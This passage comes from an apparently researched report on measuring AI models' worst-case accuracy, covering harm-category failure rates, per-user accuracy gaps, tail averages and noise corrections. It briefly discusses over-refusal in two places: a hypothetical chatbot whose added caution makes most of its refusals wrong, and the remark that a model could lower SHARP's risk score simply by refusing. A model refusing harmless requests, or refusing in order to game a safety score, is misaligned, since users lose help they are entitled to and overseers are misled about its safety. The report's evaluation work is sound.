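A model may also treat text differently when it mentions certain people. CivilComments tests this with online comments that a model must label toxic or not toxic. Each group combines one of those labels with a demographic identity mentioned in the comment, such as a religion or a race. If a classifier has learned to associate the name of a minority with abuse, it will wrongly flag harmless comments about that minority, and its accuracy on that group will be low. *Change is Hard*, by Yang and colleagues, uses a version with eight identity attributes, in which the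 smallest group makes up 0.7% of the training comments. A classifier trained in the ordinary way, to minimise average error, had a worst-group accuracy of 63.2%. Methods without access to group labels scored between 28.4% and 68.6%.

Developers save many versions of a model during training and then pick one. On CivilComments, picking the version with the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 13.7 points below the best available. Picking by the lower of the two accuracies on toxic and non-toxic comments, which requires no information about identities, reduced that gap to 3.2 points. The models were classifiers rather than chatbots, and the inputs were not adversarial.

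### Accuracy by type of user

Groups can also be defined by who is asking instead of by the question. In the experiment with user biographies described earlier, Poole-Dayan and colleagues varied users' education, country and command of English. They gave each model the 1,000 SciQ questions and the 817 TruthfulQA questions four times. They instructed the models only to pick one of the answer choices, and the instruction did not mention the biography. Every imaginary user asked the same questions, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain a gap between users. Most other ways of grouping do not rule out that explanation.

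One experiment used pairs of biographies that differed in education but kept the same hobbies and very similar wording. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | No biography | US, high education | Iran, high education | US, low education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
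| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

The less educated Iranian is Claude's worst group on both tests. On TruthfulQA, the same user is Llama 3's best group. GPT-4 barely changes.

In a separate experiment on English proficiency, all three models were significantly less accurate on TruthfulQA when the user was not a native speaker. On SciQ, Claude and Llama 3 showed a similar drop, with weaker statistical support. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both less educated and not native speakers. The researchers also compared men and women by changing only the name in a biography. For highly educated users from the US, Iran and China, Claude averaged 79.5% on TruthfulQA for the men and 77.4%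 for the women.

Llama 3 scored 67.4% on SciQ with the biography of the highly educated American in the table, almost as low as with the less educated Iranian's. With an anonymised biography written by a real American doctoral student, it scored 89.1% under a man's name and 90.2% under a woman's. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report no systematic difference between human-written and generated biographies, but this gap is about 22 points, larger than most of the gaps between groups. Some property of the generated text, rather than the user's education or country, may have caused the low score. An evaluator who wants to measure accuracy for "less educated users" therefore needs many biographies from that group, since each is only one sample.

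Claude's results fit the pattern better in another set of biographies of less educated users. It scored about 92% on SciQ for Americans, 84% for Chinese users and 80% for Iranians. GPT-4 also lost some accuracy, falling from 96.2% to between 93.1% and 94.1%.

The findings are older than the paper's March 2026 publication in conference proceedings suggests. The researchers first posted it in June 2024 and tested a January 2024 preview of GPT-4, the February 2024 release of Claude 3 Opus and the smallest Llama 3 model. The method also works for current models, but they may do better or worse than the models tested.

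### Failure rates by harm category

For safety tests, the natural groups are types of harm. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, tested 11 open-weight models on 3,489 harmful prompts in Chinese and English, which they sorted into 11 categories. A language model judged each response against criteria specific to that prompt, and its verdicts agreed with human ones on 95% of a sample of 236 responses. Three of the models had similar overall rates of unsafe responses:

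| Harm category | Kimi-K2.6 | MiniMax-M3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and hate | 13.2% | 15.0% | 18.3% |
| Sexual content | 16.2% | 14.7% | 18.6% |
| Privacy | 21.8% | 21.1% | 22.4% |
| Misinformation | 17.3% | 16.7% | 21.9% |
| Violent and illegal activities | 25.3% | 25.0% | 25.2% |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 16.1% | 18.8% | 13.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 24.3% | 20.4% | 30.4% |
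| Suicide and self-harm | 13.0% | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 10.6% | 15.4% |
| Intellectual property | 22.3% | 27.3% | 22.5% |
| Manipulation | 16.7% | 17.5% | 17.6% |
| All prompts | 18.6% | 18.9% | 20.9% |

Each model has a different worst group. Kimi's worst-group accuracy is 74.7%, on violent and illegal activities; MiniMax's is 72.7%, on intellectual property; and DeepSeek's is 69.6%, on cybersecurity. The name of the group matters too, because MiniMax fails most often on intellectual property, but most buyers would worry more about its 18.8% failure rate on weapons of mass destruction.

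Li and colleagues tested models without the filters that companies add to their products, and included no closed commercial systems. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which did include some, reports a similar pattern. GPT-4o and Grok 4 gave unsafe responses to 32.0% and 31.5% of its prompts, but GPT-4o failed more often on illegal activities (42.1% against 22.8%) and Grok 4 failed more often on cyber threats (46.4% against 41.1%). In a test of assistants that process images and sound, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found that Muse Spark 1.2 had a much lower unsafe rate than other models but was still disproportionately weak on psychological harm.

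The table from Li and colleagues is a flawed measure of worst-group accuracy because some categories contain a larger share of harder attacks than others. The figures combine a base set of prompts, some already adversarial, with a set of harder attacks that raised every model's unsafe rate to between 1.9 and 8.4 times its base-set rate. The published rates imply that the harder attacks make up about 39% of the items on violent and illegal activities and about 22% of those on misinformation.

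Combining the base and harder sets can reverse a comparison between categories when the mix of the two sets differs by category. GLM-5.2 did worse on misinformation than on violent and illegal activities in both the base set (11.3% unsafe against 8.7%) and the harder set (66.7% against 48.6%). In the combined figures, however, misinformation looks slightly safer, at 23.8% against 24.2%. GLM-5.2's weakest category is intellectual property in the combined figures but misinformation in the harder set. An evaluator who wants each group's accuracy under attack should use the harder set by itself, or give both sets the same weight in every category.

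### How finely to divide

Li and colleagues also divided their 11 categories into 34 subcategories. In the next table, accuracy is the share of responses that the judge labeled safe.

| Model | All prompts | Worst of 11 categories | Worst of 34 subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 92.2% | 86.0% | 77.4% (copyright) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.9% | 82.1% | 65.6% (sex industry and products) |
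| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.4% | 74.7% | 60.5% (animal welfare and regulated activities) |
| MiniMax-M3 | 81.1% | 72.7% | 62.4% (copyright) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.8% | 41.2% | 29.6% (pseudoscience and superstition) |

Kimi scores higher than MiniMax on the 11 categories but lower on the 34 subcategories. The broad categories hid differences between models. Kimi, MiniMax and DeepSeek are within 0.3 points of each other on violent and illegal activities overall, but up to 8.3 points apart on the animal welfare subcategory.

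The last column cannot be higher than the one before it, because a category's accuracy is a weighted average of its subcategories' accuracies. Splitting groups can therefore lower worst-group accuracy but cannot raise it. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a study of image classifiers, warns that this makes the score unreliable when groups are many and small. For the same reason, the worst of 34 groups in one test is not comparable with the worst of 11 in another.

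Results for small groups are noisy because they are based on few prompts. The rates for some of the 34 subcategories are consistent with only about 28 prompts each, in which case one response changes the result by 3.6 points. Li and colleagues have a third level with 84 labels and an average of 42 prompts per label, 13 of them from the harder set. In the HarmBench results above, two other versions of Mistral-Large complied with 4% and 0% of the 25 requests about harassment, a difference of one response. The lowest of many noisy figures also tends to be too low, even if the model has no real weak spot.

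With one attempt per item, 100 items are enough to keep a group's standard error at or below five points, whatever its true accuracy. Eleven groups would then need 1,100 attacked items, and 84 would need 8,400. An evaluator who can't run that many should merge groups before the test. Another option is to average the lowest few groups, and *Stylized Meta-Album* proposes the lowest three. In the four-topic example this would give (40 + 70 + 80) / 3 ≈ 63%, which is steadier than 40% but much less informative about medicine.

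Worst-group accuracy depends on which traits define the groups. Every user has an education level and a country, so an evaluator can group by either or both. With Claude's SciQ scores, grouping by education alone gives a worst-group accuracy of 80.5%, for less educated users, and grouping by country alone gives 82.1%, for Iranians. Only grouping by both reveals the 69.3% for less educated Iranians. But combining traits multiplies the number of groups, and five traits with three values each would produce 243.

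*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) avoids this growth by finding the worst group for each attribute separately and averaging those minimums. A simplified version of this method, applied to education and country, would give Claude 81.3%. However, it misses failures that depend on a combination of traits, and here the combination was the main finding. A reasonable compromise is to cross only the traits that someone has reason to suspect of interacting.

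### What the lowest group leaves out

In the four-topic example, worst-group accuracy would still be 40% if accuracy on both science and law had been 41% instead of 80% and 70%. Evaluators should therefore publish every group's accuracy next to the minimum.

Worst-group accuracy also doesn't measure differences within the worst group. An accuracy of 40% on medicine could mean that the model has a 40% chance of answering each question correctly, or that it is always right about common illnesses and always wrong about drug interactions. Worst-group accuracy is a floor for overall accuracy only while the contents of each group stay the same. When Jo and colleagues changed which examples of a small group were used for training and which for testing, leading methods that had been robust failed badly. These included methods that build on group DRO, which trains a model to do well on its worst group.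 An attacker can make the same kind of change by asking only about drug interactions.

A third omission is *precision*, the share of a model's positive verdicts that are right, such as the share of its refusals that were warranted. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 harmful requests and 900 harmless ones. It refuses 60 of the harmful ones and 18 of the harmless ones, so its accuracy is 60% on the harmful group and 98% on the harmless group. After its developer makes it more cautious, it refuses 85 harmful requests and 135 harmless ones. Accuracy is now 85% in both groups, so worst-group accuracy has risen by 25 points. But most of the requests it refuses are now harmless, and the precision of its refusals has fallen from 60/78 = 77% to 85/220 = 39%.

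In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues found this pattern in trained classifiers. They trained more than 10,000 models and, on representative datasets, found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, the lowest of the precisions they calculated for each model. Equal-weighted accuracy rose with worst-group accuracy. They consider the loss of precision alarming for uses such as medical diagnosis, where low precision means many false alarms. They call the trade-off fundamental, which seems too strong, because the correlation only describes what current training methods tend to do. If the chatbot had learned to refuse 85 harmful requests while still refusing only 18 harmless ones, both worst-group accuracy and precision would have improved.

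Later work supports part of this result. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) also finds that equal-weighted accuracy and worst-group accuracy rise together, but it does not examine precision. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) indirectly supports the other part. It rescaled a trained classifier's scores for each class, which changes how readily the model gives each answer without retraining it. In one experiment, this raised worst-group accuracy from 76.3% to 89.3% and lowered average accuracy from 97.2% to 94.1%. The paper suggests that some training methods may achieve their gains in much the same way, and a similar shift lowered the imaginary chatbot's precision. Nobody seems to have repeated the precision comparison directly or tried it on chatbots under attack. Until someone does, a safety evaluator who reports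 worst-group accuracy on harmful requests should also report the precision of refusals and the mix of requests, because precision depends on how rare the harmful ones are.

Computing worst-group accuracy this way assumes that the evaluator has identified the right groups. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) instead measures the worst result over every subpopulation above a chosen size, without a list of named groups, so the evaluator only has to decide how small a subpopulation is still worth protecting.

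## Computing bottom-quartile accuracy

Bottom-quartile accuracy needs no group labels, so a weakness can lower it even if nobody had identified that weakness beforehand. However, the metric requires several attempts at every item, and a badly written question can be mistaken for a weakness of the model.

### The procedure

The evaluator runs the model several times on each item under attack, with the same variants and number of attempts throughout. The evaluator then sorts the items by the model's success rate and averages the rates in the lowest quarter.

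Suppose eight items have success rates of 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The mean is 5.8 / 8 = 72.5%. The bottom quartile is the two items with the lowest rates, so bottom-quartile accuracy is (0.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 25%.

Model B succeeds 95% of the time on four fifths of the items and 20% of the time on the rest. Its worst quarter is therefore the weak fifth plus another 5% of the test, which gives the 35% accuracy quoted earlier: (0.20 × 20% + 0.05 × 95%) / 0.25.

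The quartile cut-off is the success rate at the upper edge of the worst quarter of items, whereas bottom-quartile accuracy is the average over that whole quarter. For the eight items, the cut-off is 40%. For model B it is 95%, because the weak items fill only a fifth of the test and the edge of the quarter falls among the strong ones. If B's success rate on the weak items dropped from 20% to zero, bottom-quartile accuracy would fall from 35% to 19%, but the cut-off would stay at 95%. A paper that reports "the 25th percentile" of item accuracy is reporting the cut-off, which may be completely unaffected by a severe weakness.

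### Why one attempt per item is not enough

With a single attempt per item, each item's success rate is either 0% or 100%. Let e be the error rate, the share of items the model gets wrong. If e is below 25%, all the wrong answers fall in the worst quarter, where they make up e / 0.25 = 4e of the items, so bottom-quartile accuracy is 1 − 4e. If e is 25% or more, wrong answers fill the whole quarter and bottom-quartile accuracy is zero.

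The score therefore depends only on the mean. A mean of 95% becomes 80%, a mean of 90% becomes 60%, and any mean of 75% or less becomes zero. Models A and B both have a mean of 80%, so a large test with one attempt per item would give each of them about 20%, although their true bottom-quartile accuracies are 80% and 35%. Averaging the worst quarter of all pooled attempts has the same effect, so the evaluator must average the attempts on each item before selecting the worst quarter of items.

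Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, proved the general rule that when each item has one right-or-wrong score, the error rate over the worst share α of the items is e / α, up to a maximum of 100%, where e is the overall error rate. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) notes that the cut-off can then only be 0 or 1, and that all models tie once their errors make up the whole of that worst share.

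An example from Zhai and colleagues shows how much success rates between 0 and 1 can change the result. A model that is right on 90% of items and always gives the same answers scores 0% on its worst tenth. If each question instead goes to one of five such models, chosen at random, and no two of them fail on the same item, mean accuracy is still 90%. But every item now has a success rate of at least 80%, so the worst tenth scores 80%. Language models that choose their words partly at random behave more like this mixture, but testing them only once per item makes them look like the fixed model.

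Rewording a question often changes whether a model gets it right. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares 21 models on several wordings of each question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the median model correctly answered at least one rewording of 64% of the questions it had failed in their original wording, and failed at least one rewording of 18% of those it had originally answered correctly. Ranking the questions by their original wording alone would have misplaced many of them.

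Even with more attempts per item, bottom-quartile accuracy still depends only on the mean if fewer than a quarter of the items have success rates below 100%, because the worst quarter then contains every failure in the test. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) derives the equivalent result for repeated runs of an automated workflow. In general, a model with mean accuracy m has a bottom-quartile accuracy between 4m − 3 (or zero, if that is negative) and m. The lower limit holds because the worst quarter cannot contain more failures than the whole test. With a mean of 80%, bottom-quartile accuracy can be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and Model A is at the top of that range.

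### The score as conditional value at risk

Bottom-quartile accuracy is conditional value at risk (CVaR) with the worst share set at 25%. Most papers define CVaR for losses, where higher is worse. If the loss is each item's failure rate, the 25% CVaR equals 100% minus bottom-quartile accuracy.

Papers label averages over the worst results differently. *SHARP*, the test of social harms mentioned earlier, uses "CVaR95" for the average over the worst 5% of prompts. *DARC* (2026), a paper on choosing responses when human raters disagree, uses "CVaR10%" for the average over the lowest 10%. A reader who confused the two conventions could think "CVaR95" covers the worst 95% of prompts.

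When a quarter of the test is not a whole number of items, the item at the edge counts in part. Let p(1) be the lowest success rate, p(2) the next lowest, and so on up to p(N). Let r = N / 4 and let k be r rounded up. Then:

bottom-quartile accuracy = [p(1) + … + p(k − 1) + (1 − k + r) × p(k)] / r

*CVaR-RMD* (2026), a paper on designing search algorithms, gives this formula for losses, and it is rewritten here for success rates. If two items with 100% success rates were added to the eight above, r would be 2.5 and the third-lowest item would count half, so the score would be (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.35) / 2.5 = 34%. *DARC* instead rounds up to a whole number of items, so it would average the lowest three and get 40%. On a test of 1,000 items, both methods give the same score.

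A second formula finds the same number without sorting:

bottom-quartile accuracy = the largest value, over all thresholds t, of t − (4 / N) × (the sum of the shortfalls below t)

An item's shortfall is t minus its success rate, or zero if its success rate is at least t. For the original eight items, the expression has these values:

| Threshold t | Sum of shortfalls | Value of the expression |
|---|---|---|
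| 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 10% |

Raising t by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and adds four times that amount, multiplied by the share of items below t, to what the formula subtracts. The result therefore rises while fewer than a quarter of the items lie below t and falls once more than a quarter do, so the maximum is at the quartile cut-off, which here can be any value from 0.4 to 0.7. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* credits this form partly to R. T. Rockafellar and S. Uryasev. The form is useful mostly for training, where a smooth search over t is easier than repeated sorting.

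The third formula says most about attackers. Give each item a weight w(i), with the weights adding up to 1. Equal weights would be 1 / N each. Now let someone hostile choose the weights, on condition that no item gets more than 4 / N, four times its equal share:

bottom-quartile accuracy = the smallest possible sum of w(i) × p(i)

An adversary choosing item weights to minimize average accuracy gives the maximum weight, 4 / N, to the worst item, then to the next worst, until the weights sum to 1. This takes exactly a quarter of the items, so the result is the plain average accuracy of those items.

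Bottom-quartile accuracy is thus the lowest accuracy the model can have if no item becomes more than four times as common as it was in the test. For model B, the weak fifth could grow to 80% of the traffic, and accuracy would be 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 95%, which is again 35%. An attacker who sends only weak items multiplies their share by five, and accuracy falls to 20%. The score is therefore a lower bound only for shifts in traffic within the fourfold limit. Like any weighted average, it also assumes that each item's success rate stays as measured.

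### What it guarantees to groups

Every group that holds at least a quarter of the items, whether or not anyone has identified it, has an accuracy at least as high as the bottom-quartile accuracy. Suppose a group has n of the N items, with n ≥ N / 4. Its accuracy is the weighted average that puts weight 1 / n on each of its items and zero on the others. Since 1 / n is at most 4 / N, the hostile chooser could have picked these weights. Bottom-quartile accuracy is the lowest average the chooser can reach, so the group's accuracy can't be lower.

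A group smaller than a quarter of the test may score below the bottom-quartile accuracy, as model B's weak fifth does. How far below depends on the group's size. If bottom-quartile accuracy is 90%, failures in the worst quarter make up 10% of 25%, or 2.5%, of all attempts. If those failures were all in one group with 5% of the items, the group's accuracy would be 50%, which is the lowest possible for a group of that size.

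Worst-group accuracy can be higher or lower than bottom-quartile accuracy on the same results. In the earlier four-topic example, medicine had 5% of the items and law 10%. If every item has its topic's success rate, the worst quarter takes in both of these topics and another 10% of the test from science:

(5 × 40% + 10 × 70% + 10 × 80%) / 25 = 68%

If instead the model either always or never answers a given item correctly, the 17% of items it fails all fall in the bottom quartile, so a mean of 83% gives a bottom-quartile accuracy of 1 − 4 × 17% = 32%. Worst-group accuracy is 40% in both cases. In the first case, the model is weak on one small topic, and bottom-quartile accuracy averages those items with better ones. In the second, it fails items throughout the test, mostly outside medicine, and grouping by topic averages those failures with successes.

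### Which quarter of the items

An evaluator who has both clean and attacked results can choose the quarter of items in other ways. The table adds invented clean success rates for the eight items.

| Item | Clean | Attacked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
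| 8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Mean | 85% | 72.5% | −12.5 points |

Each rule for choosing the quarter selects a different pair of items:

| Rule | Items | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest before the attack | 5 and 8 | 45% | 45% |
| Hardest under attack | 7 and 8 | 60% | 25% |
| Lost most | 6 and 7 | 100% | 55% |

Accuracy on the items that were hardest before the attack shows whether the attack makes existing weaknesses worse, which it doesn't in the example. Because this list is fixed in advance, an evaluator can use it to compare several attacks or defences on the same questions. *DARC* similarly ranks prompts by how much disagreement the baseline method's responses are likely to cause, keeps the top 20%, and compares all methods on those. But a fixed list misses item 7, which the model always got right until the attack.

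Bottom-quartile accuracy, as defined here, is computed from the quarter of items with the lowest accuracy under attack. This is the right choice for estimating how the model would do against people who seek out its failures, since they don't care whether it would also have failed without the attack. But it is a poor measure of the attack's effect. The model nearly always got item 8 wrong even without the attack, and a model with many such items would have a low score without any attack. Two models may also have quite different items in their bottom quartiles, in which case their scores don't compare them on the same questions.

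To measure worst-tail degradation, *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) ranks questions by how much their success rate changes when irrelevant text surrounds them, then averages the losses of the most degraded K%. In the example, this is 45 points, against an average loss of 12.5. A developer looking for what the attack broke should start with these items, because they lost the most. The measure is less useful to a buyer, because a model can lose 45 points on a quarter of the items and still answer them more reliably than a competitor that did poorly even without the attack.

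Worst-tail degradation also limits how far bottom-quartile accuracy can fall. Take the quarter that is worst under attack. Before the attack, its accuracy was at least the clean bottom-quartile accuracy, because no quarter can be lower than the lowest one. Its average loss was at most the worst-tail degradation, because no quarter can lose more than the one that lost most. So:

attacked bottom-quartile accuracy ≥ clean bottom-quartile accuracy − worst-tail degradation

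In the example, bottom-quartile accuracy fell from 45% to 25%, well within the limit of 45 points.

The same reasoning applies to a defence. If average accuracy has not fallen on the quarter of items that a defence hurts most, then neither mean nor bottom-quartile accuracy has fallen. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) uses this argument to certify quick decision rules, written by language models, for tasks such as assigning work to servers. The check can catch losses that an overall average misses. In the paper's tests of rules for admitting jobs to graphics processors, those chosen for average performance did worse than serving jobs in order of arrival on 7.5% of job streams, and were 9.2% worse on average over the worst 5% of streams.

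### How large a tail

The 25% cutoff has no special theoretical justification. It is easy to explain, and in a test of 1,000 items it leaves 250 to average, while a 5% cutoff would leave 50. But the choice of cutoff can change which model looks better. Suppose a model C always fails on 5% of the items and succeeds 84.2% of the time on the others, so its mean accuracy is also 80%.

| Share of items in the tail | Model A | Model B | Model C |
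|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 65% | 76% |
| 25% | 80% | 35% | 67% |
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 42% |
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

C is far ahead of B at 25% but well behind it at 5%. An evaluator who reports the 25% figure should therefore also report the 10% and 5% figures, if the test is large enough, and note any change in ranking.

Expected changes in requests and the size of the groups that need protection are better reasons than habit for choosing a tail size. An evaluator who expects some kinds of request to become ten times as common should use a 10% tail, because the largest increase a tail covers is one divided by its share of the data. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* suggests starting from the smallest group that needs protection. In its example, a model predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and the smallest racial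 group among patients aged 50 or over makes up 5% of the data, so the tail should be 5%.

The same paper gives an alternative for people who cannot settle on a share. They choose the lowest acceptable accuracy and report the smallest tail that still meets it. If that accuracy is 50%, the smallest tail is about 12% of the test for C and 33% for B. For A, a tail of any size passes. A smaller number is better because it means the model still performs acceptably on smaller tails of the test.

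The usefulness of bottom-quartile accuracy also depends on how difficult the test is. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, the median model answered 77.8% of GSM8K questions correctly in every formulation. The other 22.2% fit inside the worst quarter, so bottom-quartile accuracy would give no information beyond the mean. On TruthfulQA, the median model failed 23.4% of the questions in every formulation. Those questions would fill nearly the whole quarter, keeping the score below 7%. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, the median model failed 31.1% of the questions in at least one formulation but only 6.6% in all of them, so the worst 25% can be used to distinguish between models. A smaller tail would work better on GSM8K, and a larger one on TruthfulQA. The formulations differed only in wording, and adversarial attacks would lower the success rates further.

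### Odd and faulty items

When a tail is made up of the worst-scoring individual items, many of them may be items that don't matter. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, ran into this problem when training small models to predict text. They measured results by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. A model trained only on restaurant reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews, compared with 43 for one trained on 10% reviews and 90% news. The researchers wanted a model that would do well on either kind of text, so they tried concentrating training on the sentences with the highest losses.

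The method failed badly when the worst-case set could include any sentences, with perplexity on the reviews above 80 for every mixture of reviews and news. Oren and colleagues explain that such a set can consist entirely of garbled sentences, unlike any text a user would want the model to handle.

To fix this, they took the tail over topics. They used software to sort the sentences into ten topics and concentrated training on the topics with the highest average losses, so that a few garbled sentences could no longer dominate. They also measured each topic's loss against that of a simple model built for that topic alone, because news is harder for any model to predict than restaurant reviews. Without this correction, training focused almost entirely on news. With both changes, perplexity on the reviews was 5.5 points lower than after ordinary training.

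The objection is weaker for evaluation than for training, because evaluation does not use up any of the model's capacity on faulty items. But those items still distort the score. If 5% of the items have a wrong answer key, a model that is always right will be marked wrong on all of them. Its measured accuracy will be 95% overall, 80% in the bottom quartile, and zero over the worst 5% of items.

Faults like these are common in published tests. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes a manual check of every error that a set of models made on well-known tests. Depending on the test, faults in the questions or answer keys caused between 0% and 93% of those errors. The models still made real mistakes on almost every corrected test, so the bottom quarter included some real failures. Attacks can add more faults, for instance when a paraphrase drops a fact the model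 needs. An evaluator should read the items in the bottom quarter before publishing the score. Deleting every item that all models fail would be quicker but would also hide weaknesses the models share.

Taking the tail over topics has a drawback too, because it misses any weakness that affects only part of a topic, as worst-group accuracy does. In the four-topic example, it gives 68%, the same as if every item had its topic's success rate. The topic tail is a sensible choice when the concern is that the mix of topics will change. The tail over items is more relevant against an attacker who picks individual questions, provided that someone has checked the items.

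*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* describes a method between these two. The evaluator lists relevant traits, such as a user's age or the length of a prompt, and fits a second model to predict the average loss for each combination of traits. The evaluator then takes the tail of those predictions. This reduces the effect of single unusual items without requiring predefined groups, but the result depends on the second model's accuracy.

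### A tail average in use

*SHARP* uses CVaR as its main score and tests 11 models on 901 prompts about socially sensitive subjects. Three language models judged each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability, and the researchers combined the judgements into one risk score with no upper limit. Because the scores are graded, the mean does not determine the tail average, even with one response per prompt. The worst 5% is about 45 prompts. The table shows five of the models, and lower numbers are better.

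| Model | Mean risk | Average over the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 |

The published results in *SHARP* don't support its claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. The 11 models rank in the same order by mean and by tail, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places, and their tail scores differ by only 8%. The paper also presents GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-Chat as a pair whose order depends on the measure, but they rank seventh and eighth on both, and the difference between their tail scores is within sampling error.

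The tail better shows how each model's risk is distributed. The worst 5% of prompts account for about 53% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total risk score (0.05 × 1.689 / 0.158) and about 19% of Llama 3.1 405B's. Claude's developer could therefore remove about half of the measured risk by fixing the responses to about 45 prompts, while Llama's risk is spread across many more.

Using a 10% or 2.5% tail instead of 5% changed the order of the models by only one swap between neighbours. *SHARP*'s test did not include an attack, and some of the models tested also served as judges. A model could also lower its risk score by refusing to answer, since *SHARP* does not measure whether a response is useful.

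## Checking that a low tail score is real

A low tail score may reflect a real weakness in the model. But selecting the worst results of a test also selects for unlucky answers and flawed questions, which lower the score.

### How low luck alone can go

Model A, from the earlier comparison, has an 80% chance of answering any item correctly. Suppose an evaluator tests it once on each of 1,000 items, in twenty groups of 50. The model has no weak group, but the standard error of each group's accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 5.7 points, and the lowest of twenty such figures will usually be well below 80%. If F(k) is the chance that a group gets k items or fewer right, then:

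expected lowest number right = sum over k from 0 to 49 of [1 − F(k)]²⁰ ≈ 34.5

The expected worst-group accuracy is therefore 69%, or 34.5 correct answers out of 50. By chance alone, the worst group will score 66% or less in about one test in four, and 60% or less in about one in fifty. With 200 items in each group, the expected worst-group accuracy would rise to about 75%.

Bottom-quartile accuracy has the same problem. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 80% on every item of a large test, and the evaluator tries it ten times on each. About 12.1% of the items will have six or fewer right answers, and the rest of the worst quarter will have seven. Chance alone lowers the average over that quarter to 6.36 out of ten, or 64%.

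| Attempts per item | Expected bottom-quartile accuracy (true value 80%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 20 | 68% |
| 40 | 72% |
| 100 | 75% |

Adding items does not help here, because the number of unlucky items grows in proportion to the size of the test. More attempts per item do help, but halving the error takes about four times as many.

Luck also narrows the measured gap between models. Model B, which is weak on one fifth of the items, would score about 32% with ten attempts per item, only three points below its true 35%. Model A's score would fall by 16 points, so the measured gap would be 32 points instead of the true 45.

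### Simulating a test with no real effect

The *noise floor* of a tail score is the value that sampling chance alone would produce, and an evaluator can estimate it by simulation. For worst-group accuracy, one method is to keep every item's result, shuffle the group labels a thousand times, and record the lowest group accuracy each time. The shuffled groups have the same sizes as the real ones but no shared weakness. If the real minimum is lower than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. For bottom-quartile accuracy, the evaluator can simulate a model whose probability of answering each item correctly is the real model's mean accuracy. The 64% above comes from this method.

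*The Illusion of Robustness* measures worst-tail degradation, the average loss among the items that irrelevant text harms most, and uses a simulation to correct it for noise. The researchers collected twenty answers to each question without added text, and two answers with each of ten added texts. They then drew a simulated baseline and ten simulated sets of altered answers from the twenty ordinary answers, and calculated the degradation as usual. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average, called the noise floor, from the observed degradation.

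The floor, which is the loss that would appear even if the added text had done nothing, can account for most of the measured loss. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro appeared to lose 26.1 points on its most degraded tenth of questions. The floor was 18.4 points, about 70% of that loss. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, GPT-5.4 appeared to lose 36.8 points, but the floor was only 10.6.

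Subtracting the floor is a rough correction, and the paper does not claim the resulting estimate is unbiased. The floor describes a case where chance alone determines which items land in the tail. When some items really are much worse than others, they fill the tail regardless of chance, so subtracting the whole floor removes too much.

### Ranking on one set of answers and scoring on another

A more direct remedy is to split each item's answers at random into two halves, use one half to find the worst items, and compute their score from the other. An item that ranked among the worst only because of bad luck in the first half is no more likely than any other item to be unlucky in the second. The evaluator then swaps the halves, repeats the process with new random splits, and averages the results. *The Illusion of Robustness* used 200 splits.

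If the score is a loss of accuracy, the evaluator also needs to split the clean answers between ranking and scoring. Otherwise, an item with lucky clean answers will seem to have lost a lot of accuracy in both steps.

The next table compares the methods on a large test with ten attempts per item. It adds model D, which succeeds 90% of the time on half the items and 70% on the other half. All three models have a mean accuracy of 80%.

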